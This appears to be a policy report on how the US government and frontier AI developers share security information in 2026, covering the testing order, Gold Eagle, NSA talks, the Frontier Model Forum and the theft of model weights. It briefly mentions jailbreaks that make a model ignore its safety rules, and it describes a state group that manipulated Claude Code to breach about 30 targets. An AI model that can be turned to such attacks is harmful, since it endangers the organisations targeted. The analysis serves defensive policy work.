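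## 2026: New channels between the government and AI developers

AI developers don't need a defense contract to exchange security information with the government. Anthropic, for example, briefed officials on Mythos without relying on its Pentagon award. The White House called for a new sharing center in July 2025 and ordered two more channels in June 2026. These channels mostly carry information about AI models or software flaws the models have found, and most of it goes to the government. Warnings about people trying to attack the developers are much rarer.

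| Channel | Main flow of information | Does it warn developers about attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI information sharing center | Threat information among AI companies, agencies and critical industries | It could, but it apparently hasn't opened |
| Model testing under the June 2026 order | Developers give agencies early access to new models | The order doesn't require it |
| Gold Eagle | Developers and others report software flaws to the government | No, though developers benefit from the repairs |
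| Private talks with the NSA | Developers tell officials about unreleased models and research | There is no public sign of it |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Developers inform one another | Yes |

### The planned AI information sharing center

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would run it and use it to share information about threats to AI security across critical industries, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Unlike other ISACs, which each serve one industry, it would cover a technology that all those industries use.

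On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters he knew of no launch date for the AI information-sharing center. He said officials were still considering a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have announced anything more definite, and the center apparently doesn't exist. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations and found no publicly verifiable progress on 33 of them by August 27, but doesn't name the center among those 33.

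If the center opens, AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For example, a developer that noticed someone using its model to write fake invoices aimed at aircraft suppliers could tell the center, and officials could warn the suppliers. That would protect the suppliers, but the developer would learn who might be trying to steal its model weights only if another developer or an agency used the center to report an attack on an AI company.

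Andersen said the government didn't want to duplicate what companies already had. IT-ISAC, the IT industry's sharing center, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing ISACs should handle AI threats. Andersen also wanted to avoid a design that would lead the industry to set up a parallel group later. The telecom companies set up such a group in May 2026, partly because some of them had hesitated to share information with officials present.

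The center could matter more to AI developers than to most industries. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which receive free federal services and tailored threat intelligence. But officials haven't settled the center's design, so developers can't yet know who would see their reports or whether regulators could use them.

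### Model testing under the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which allows the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected that version in May, hours before a planned signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

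The order directs the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The label depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't hack well wouldn't receive it.

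Developers can't refuse the label, even if they decline to take part in the program. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA assigns the label using a test that developers can't see or contest. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not find out how its model did. There is some justification for keeping the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The label also imposes no duties by itself.

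A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". For example, if it plans to give the model to a group of banks and power companies on September 30 and sell it to the public in November, the government could start testing as early as August 31 and could find a problem before those companies had the model. The developer and the government can also choose the early partners together.

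David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. That seems plausible if officials can test a model while the company runs its own checks. But the shorter period gives officials less time to find dangerous abilities that appear only after long experimentation.

The order requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure for any model that the government receives. These rules matter because each extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft. But the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that wants firm protection would need a separate agreement.

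The order also states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Senator Mark Warner has proposed making NSA review mandatory, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

The order's opening section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of the order's instructions requires an agency to warn AI developers about hackers or help them guard their weights. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that companies that engage early could build credibility with national security agencies. A developer on good terms with the NSA might hear sooner about a threat to its systems, but the order doesn't promise that.

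Agencies had until August 1 to design the tests and the access program. They appeared to miss the deadline. The White House later said they had finished on time, but it did not disclose the contents of the program or who had reviewed it. In August the White House told major developers that the testing would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which a developer can't take back if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

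### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic's Mythos can discover thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used programs. If several companies use such models on the same software, they will report many of the same flaws, and the software's maintainers will have to sort through the duplicates.

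The June order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and critical industries. Its members would coordinate their searches for flaws, check that the flaws were real and decide which to fix first.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14, twelve days after the deadline, and named it Gold Eagle. According to CyberScoop, the Treasury would manage Gold Eagle, which was already receiving reports. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that developers of open-source AI models would take part but didn't name any, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. The administration hadn't specified who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive information, according to SC Media's *White House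 launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

A month later, CISA described a more modest plan in which Gold Eagle would sort incoming reports before they entered VINCE, the agency's existing platform for coordinated disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately so that the software's maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

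Suppose two developers' models find the same flaw in the remote-access gateway that the aircraft-parts maker uses, and each developer reports it. Gold Eagle should match the two reports, confirm the flaw, and open a single case in VINCE. The gateway's maker then writes a fix, and the parts maker's technician installs it.

This sorting could be useful even without the broader plan. False alarms and unusable entries had already frustrated some users of the government's automated indicator feed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

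Faegre Drinker noted that other critics doubted that the Treasury had the authority to coordinate everyone, or that the people who handle disclosures could keep up with reports arriving as fast as AI could produce them. They also worried about collecting so many unfixed flaws in one place, because a hacker who broke into that platform could find ways into other systems before their owners knew about the flaws.

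Companies that report flaws voluntarily rely on the 2015 sharing law for protection from lawsuits, which currently runs only to December 11.

Gold Eagle deals with security weaknesses, whereas DCISE's warnings describe attackers. An AI developer that uses the same gateway as the parts maker would benefit from the fix, but it wouldn't learn whether a particular hacking group was trying to break into its network. Developers may instead be the ones giving the government information about attackers. Anthropic, which SC Media expected to join, had committed to giving federal officials advance access to some of its threat intelligence.

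### The NSA as tester, customer and source of warnings

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations with frontier developers were under way, but didn't name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

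"Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a version on government computers, or uses a model to test the security of classified networks. A national security directive in June had told defense and intelligence agencies to partner with industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA therefore wants new models for its own work as well as to judge how dangerous they are.

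The NSA was already doing some of that work with Mythos, under exceptions to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the NSA was using versions of the model to test the defenses of US military networks. The agency was also assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A developer that gives the NSA a model for testing has reason to agree in writing on whether the agency may also use it in operations.

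On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a public advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. It can collect those answers without breaking into anything, by opening accounts and asking questions. A list of malicious domains would help little against this, because a developer has to recognize which of its customers are harvesting answers.

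This advisory is a government warning about adversaries targeting AI developers, like the warnings DCISE gives defense contractors about threats to them. But the advisory was public, so the Chinese companies could read it too, and major American developers were already working together on the problem in April.

### Private talks about encryption

On December 6, 2026, Axios reported that the NSA and the leading AI developers had been talking privately since the summer about encryption, the mathematics that keeps banking, messages and much else on the internet secret. A user of the online forum LessWrong, interstice (2026), reposted the article in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

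Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models. The companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but Axios couldn't establish whether all of them did. The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected and published guidelines for upgrading encryption.

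OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of this in a joint statement the day before the article appeared. Their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House publicized the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

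Axios also described the NSA as somewhat like a secret regulator that examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". The evidence for the rejected or withdrawn models is weaker, because the article names neither the models nor its sources, and Axios's summary of the joint statement doesn't mention any models that the government held back.

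The article also doesn't explain how officials could reject a model when the June order says it does not make approval compulsory. Developers may have agreed to wait. The government also has other powers, such as restricting exports, which it did to Anthropic's models in June. If Axios is right, the testing program is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests, and a developer might be more cautious about what it tells the NSA.

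The talks do show that companies can give the NSA alarming information about their own research and have it stay secret for months. Defense contractors had feared leaks when the Pentagon first asked them about break-ins.

In these talks, too, information mostly went from the companies to the government. Axios wrote that intelligence officials feared China could steal the encryption work. That fear would be a strong reason for the NSA to tell the developers what it knew about Chinese hackers' plans, but the article doesn't report that it did. The article also notes that the companies handle their own security.

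Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, also leads what Axios calls Trump's "Super Intelligence Task Force". CISA has been missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, and experts thought its absence could hamper work with critical industries (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On November 12, task force discussions covered standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those reports would help officials see how criminals use AI, but warning developers would be a separate step.

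### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry group, in 2023. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that its members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information with one another. The White House called for an AI-ISAC four months later.

Members can share three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in AI models, such as a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The second is threats, which are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. For these, members can share the names of likely attackers, their methods, and threat indicators. The third is "capabilities of concern", abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without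 human help.

The second category is the closest thing AI developers have to what DCISE does for defense contractors. Suppose hackers send an engineer at one developer a link to a fake login page, hoping to steal the password to the server that stores the model weights. The developer can share the page's domain with the other members, who can block it and search their logs for it.

The best-known result concerns distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. A developer that spots a suspicious group of accounts could describe the pattern to the others, which might find the same customer on their own services. The report, which relied on people familiar with the matter, shows that the companies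 used the agreement but doesn't show that they stopped anyone. The Forum's page lists no figures for warnings or blocked attacks either, although the Forum published a progress update in February 2026.

It is unclear how far the law protects these exchanges. The 2015 sharing law's antitrust protection covers information about cyber threats, such as a stolen password or a malicious domain. Distillation is harder to classify, because it violates a developer's terms of service but may not involve a break-in. Information shared with a rival about a model's new skill in biology doesn't appear to be cyber threat information at all. AI developers therefore have more legal questions to consider than defense contractors do when they share a malicious domain.

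The Forum's mandate includes sharing with government, but only its member companies are parties to the March 2025 agreement, so the agreement doesn't oblige the NSA to tell them anything. If the NSA learned from a hacking group's messages that the group had registered a fake login page for one developer, the other members would hear about it only if officials told them directly or let the first developer pass the warning on.

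## Does the contractor model fit AI developers?

The Pentagon built its sharing program for thousands of companies that foreign spies attack one after another. Some of the same spies target frontier AI developers, but there are only a handful of these developers, a single theft could take their most valuable property, and little of their income comes from the military.

### State threats to AI developers

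The best-documented foreign campaign against AI developers didn't involve breaking into their networks. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording stops short of accusing the Chinese government of directing them.

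The companies hid where their requests came from by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also spread their requests over several cloud providers so that no provider saw the whole pattern. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

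State hackers also use developers' models to attack other organizations. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's prospectus for investors, reports that the company concluded with "high confidence" in September 2025 that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to breach about 30 targets. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical companies and government agencies, and a few of the attempts succeeded. Because the hackers were using Anthropic's product, the company probably saw more of the campaign than any single victim.

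There is less public evidence of break-ins at the developers themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, but Microsoft attracts spies for many reasons besides AI. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had gotten into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government, and they didn't tell the FBI.

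The clearest known theft was by an insider. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A list of malicious domains would not have stopped him, because he already had access to the files.

No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Anthropic's prospectus describes weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage, according to Zhou, but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to guard its weights better. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no security incident had prompted the delay.

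AI developers face skilled states with an obvious motive to steal from them, but no publicly known theft from a developer compares to the 614 gigabytes that Chinese hackers took from a Navy contractor. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Pentagon's reporting rule generally doesn't cover commercial model weights, so a theft could happen without the public hearing of it.

### A handful of targets

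Only about 1.6 percent of eligible contractors belong to the DIB Cybersecurity Program. Low participation would hardly be a problem among frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information through the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Adding xAI, which isn't on that list, makes seven companies, few enough for an official to contact each one directly.

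But the small number of targets also weakens the main reason for sharing, which is that hackers reuse their tools on one company after another. A group that wants a frontier model might prepare a separate operation for each developer, and it might need to breach only one.

Like defense contractors, AI developers have a supply chain. They depend on cloud companies, chip makers and suppliers of training data, and many customers reach their models through resellers. NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended comparing suspicious activity across developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because the distillation campaigns used all three. A sharing group of developers alone would miss some of that activity.

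This chain also spreads risk differently from an aircraft supply chain. A firm that coats wing parts needs drawings of only those parts, while a data center that runs a model for customers normally needs a complete set of weights. If 20 data centers each have a 1 percent chance of having their copy stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 18 percent.

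### A theft that nobody can undo

The Pentagon can change a radar after its designs are stolen, but a developer can't change weights that someone else already has. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the result widely. A report filed 72 hours after discovery might therefore help other developers, but would do little for the one that lost its model.

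A warning that comes after the break-in can still be useful, but only if it arrives before the hackers finish copying. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the developer limits traffic leaving the storage system to 100 megabits a second. Copying everything would take about 44 hours. If an indicator arrived a day after the copying began, the staff would have time to cut the connection when the hackers had a little over half the data, and they probably couldn't run an incomplete model. Without the limit, on a connection a hundred times faster, the hackers would finish in less than half an hour.

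Estimates of how much model theft would damage American companies' lead vary. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at only six to nine months and said it might be about 18 months without distillation. If he is right, a stolen model would save a Chinese developer months and would lose value as newer models appeared. Someone could still use a copy without safeguards to harm people.

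Stolen training methods could stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because a rival could apply them to its next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that this knowledge is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories.

### What the government knows that developers don't

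In the 2011 filtering pilot, the NSA's data did little for contractors that already had strong security teams. AI developers are more like those contractors than like a forty-person machine shop, and they can also learn from what hackers type into their models. Sending them tens of thousands of malicious domains a year would probably add little.

The government can also offer developers knowledge of a hacking group's plans. OpenAI has asked for faster sharing of operational threat intelligence, which TechInformed described as a gap the company can't close alone. A single message naming the target and date of a planned attack could be more useful to the targeted developer than all 131,000 indicators that DCISE sent out in fiscal 2025.

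Officials need the developers' knowledge as well. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that expertise in advanced AI remains in a handful of companies while the government is "playing catch-up". The Pentagon has tried to buy some of that expertise. The Intercept reported that its contracts with AI companies call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", on the grounds that the companies can see which dangers the next models will bring.

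Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a dubious claim with dangerous implications. A company that sells AI to the military has an obvious conflict of interest, because it has a stake in which threats the military worries about. A machine shop that reports a malicious domain has nothing to sell in response to that threat.

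### Foreign engineers and secret warnings

The DIB Cybersecurity Program limits the sharing of warnings with foreign employees. These limits are a nuisance for weapons makers, but export rules already push those companies to restrict who works on military designs. AI developers recruit worldwide, and the limits could keep a warning from the engineer who manages the storage for a model's weights if that engineer is not a citizen.

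In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes that clearing company staff will stay slow and that only a small group of US citizens will ever hold clearances. She considers it unrealistic to circulate secrets widely inside companies with many foreign employees. Instead, she would rely on one-time briefings and "tear lines", which mark off the part of an intelligence report that officials can release at a lower classification, without the details that would expose the source.

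Export controls are a further complication. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that employees of certain nationalities may need government authorization to see some technology or source code, even inside the United States. A developer might therefore have to check an engineer's nationality before sharing government secrets and again before sharing its own.

Much of this matters more for understanding an attack than for blocking one. A security chief can order everyone to change their passwords without giving a reason. But working out what the attackers want usually takes people who know the system well, and the rules may exclude some of those people.

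### A customer that also tests and restricts the product

Defense contractors worried about reporting breaches to their biggest customer. AI developers have more to worry about. The NSA might warn them about hackers, but it also assesses how dangerous their models are, and other agencies can act on those assessments.

In June 2026, government restrictions led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. It restored access on June 30, 18 days after the government stepped in. According to Hersman, the company said a narrow jailbreak had triggered the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic described the flaws the model had found as minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find such flaws a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

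Officials may have had good reasons they couldn't publish. Even so, a developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has reason to consult its lawyers before reporting it to the government. Hersman, who wants closer cooperation, described the government's use of its powers as "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and said trust was running low.

The Pentagon also has less financial influence over AI developers. Lockheed Martin once got more than 80 percent of its government contract money from the Pentagon. Anthropic's Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million, and the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $200 million every 26 hours.

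A developer that doesn't need the Pentagon's money will share only if it gets something useful back or the law requires it to. That might be good for a voluntary program. Contractors have had reasons to join unrelated to the quality of the warnings, so their membership was never good evidence that the warnings were useful.

### What warnings can't stop

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published RAND's main study of how to protect model weights. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defined five levels of security. Level 3 is meant to withstand crime syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

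Threat sharing helps most in the middle of that range. An indicator is usually a trace of an earlier attack, so it is less useful against a state that wants one model badly enough to use a new domain, a flaw nobody else has found, or a bribed employee. The NSA might learn of such a plan anyway, but developers can't count on that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. It adds that some fixes, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

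RAND's latest study in this line of work, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), proposes a building designed for level 5. It covers inference, which means running a model after training. The design divides the building into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. If a part can only receive data through such a link, a hacker who gets inside can't send the weights out through that link. The design also uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

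RAND says developers could build these centers today with proven technology, but they would be awkward to use because of their limited outside connections, hard-to-change software, and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for serving millions of ordinary customers. They also wouldn't protect a model's weights during training, when the weights have to be kept elsewhere.

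### Extending the programs that exist

OpenAI comes closest to arguing for the contractor approach. In its published plans, it asks governments to strengthen existing channels with industry and use them to share threat intelligence (OpenAI). OpenAI's Sasha Baker said the company wants to connect to the government's existing channels for cyber defense, intelligence sharing and incident response, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*.

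Baker was talking about cyber defense in general, but DCISE is one such structure, and it already has analysts, a forensic laboratory and secure ways to send a warning. The Pentagon would have to change three of its rules to make DCISE useful to AI developers, who would need to be able to join without holding covered defense information, use warnings to protect systems that hold only commercial weights, and stay in the program after a contract ended.

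Those changes are modest compared with building a new institution, but they would not solve a harder problem. The Pentagon would still run the program while bargaining with the same companies over surveillance and weapons.

### A separate center for AI threats

Hersman proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center in July 2026. Company and agency staff with security clearances would work there together and exchange classified information. Companies would report suspicious users, risky prompts and answers, worrying abilities in their models, and evidence that foreign governments were targeting them. They would not share trade secrets or records that identify ordinary users.

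To address the trust problem, her proposal would bar officials from using what companies share to punish them through regulation or law enforcement, give companies that act in good faith some protection from liability, and have both sides help govern the center. The center would neither collect foreign intelligence nor enforce the law. She modeled it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from many agencies.

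Extending the contractor model to AI developers would take considerable legal work. A developer that shares findings about weapons can break export-control law and face civil or criminal penalties, so it is often safer not to share. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change those rules, and cites the 2015 sharing law, which has lapsed twice, as a precedent for protecting companies that share.

Her center would also start with biological threats. She expects other bodies, including ISACs, to handle cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, but the planned AI-ISAC apparently doesn't exist yet. There might then be no organization to handle a secret warning about hackers who want a developer's weights, unless the center treated it as "foreign targeting". Hersman wanted officials to consider the idea during a 120-day review that followed a presidential memorandum of June 5. The review period ended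 in early October, and no agency appears to have announced such a center.

Other proposals would put the hub elsewhere. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would have the White House designate the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the hub, working with the Commerce Department's AI evaluators. That office already exists, but it oversees the intelligence agencies, so it would offer developers less separation from them than Hersman's center would. A 2024 Hoover Institution paper by Philip Zelikow and others argued for an allied system of AI threat assessment and defense, because the talent, chips and networks behind AI are spread over many countries. An allied system might suit companies with foreign engineers, but more governments would have to agree on what they could share.

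### Binding security standards first

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protecting their model weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A threat warning does little for a company that can't act on it, whether that company is an AI developer with lax security or a machine shop with one technician.

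Competition gives developers a reason to put off security. In explaining Anthropic's delay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops to protect its weights gives its rivals time to catch up. A legal standard would impose the delay on all the companies. Amodei's essay proposes principles for AI legislation.

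The Pentagon imposed more than 100 security requirements on contractors and then suspended its plan for outside assessments, partly because of the cost and a shortage of assessors. Neither problem would be a major obstacle for frontier developers. A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can pay for an assessment, and a few good teams could assess all seven companies.

Lawmakers would have more trouble deciding what to require. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for training methods, but leave each organization to weigh the value of its secrets against the cost of guarding them. Some of the measures could take years and need government help. If Congress required level 5 for weights now, developers that followed RAND's design would struggle to serve their ordinary customers. A lower standard would be practical much sooner, but the most capable states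 could still break in.

### Keeping intelligence agencies at a distance

Some critics object to the relationship itself. In *Locked Down*, Leicht wrote that officials have begun shifting control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies and giving only trusted groups access to frontier models. He added that the government's urge to control new technology seems "illiberal and dangerous" to many people.

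Even a warning service carries a risk, because a company that relies on the NSA to tell it about Chinese hackers may find it harder to refuse when the agency wants early access to a model or wants to use one in its own operations. The dispute over Anthropic's contract showed that a disagreement about one use can quickly spread to the rest of a company's relationship with the government.

Developers can share information with one another instead. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing loses its value if companies fear penalties, and that taking part shouldn't trigger a duty to report to regulators. It says information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples. The Forum also plans to explore sharing with governments. Its members can't replace what an intelligence agency knows, because none of them can legally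 break into a foreign hacking group's network and read its messages.

### Following one warning

Suppose that on a Monday the NSA reads a state hacking group's messages. The group has registered a domain that imitates an AI developer's sign-in page, and it plans to send the link on Thursday to three engineers who have access to the model weights.

If the developer belongs to the DIB Cybersecurity Program, the NSA first has to decide whether releasing the domain would reveal that the agency can read the group's messages. Suppose the NSA approves the release on Tuesday and DCISE phones the developer's security chief that afternoon. She can take the call because she is a US citizen. Under the current rule, she needs permission to block the domain on a separate system that holds only commercial weights, and to pass the warning to one of the three engineers, who is Canadian.

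The NSA's domain filter could block the domain sooner, without anyone at the developer reading a message. It wouldn't protect an engineer who opened the link at home on a connection that doesn't use the filter. A developer with no Pentagon work or information would qualify for neither service, so someone in the government would have to decide to call the developer anyway.

At Hersman's center, a cleared employee of the developer could read the secret report on Tuesday morning. He might know, as the NSA might not, that all three engineers work on moving weights between data centers, and so realize which system the group is after. The center would then write a version for uncleared staff with the domain and a warning to expect fake sign-in requests on Thursday. The Canadian engineer and the cloud company that hosts the model could both read it.

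The employee might also know that one of the engineers clicked on a similar link in May. Telling the center could help the NSA connect the two attempts. His decision would depend on how much he trusted the promise that no regulator would use the information against his company.

The developer would still want the warning under binding standards. If the law had already required it to issue sign-in keys that work only on the genuine website, the group would not get a usable login even if the fake page fooled an engineer. But without the phone call, the developer wouldn't know that a foreign government had picked out three of its employees, and the group might next offer one of them money.

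Without direct help from the intelligence agencies, the developer would have to find the domain itself. It might succeed, because some security companies alert customers to new domains that imitate their names. It could then warn the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, but not xAI unless it had joined. The NSA could publish the domain for everyone to block, but the hackers would also see the announcement and would have until Thursday to register another.
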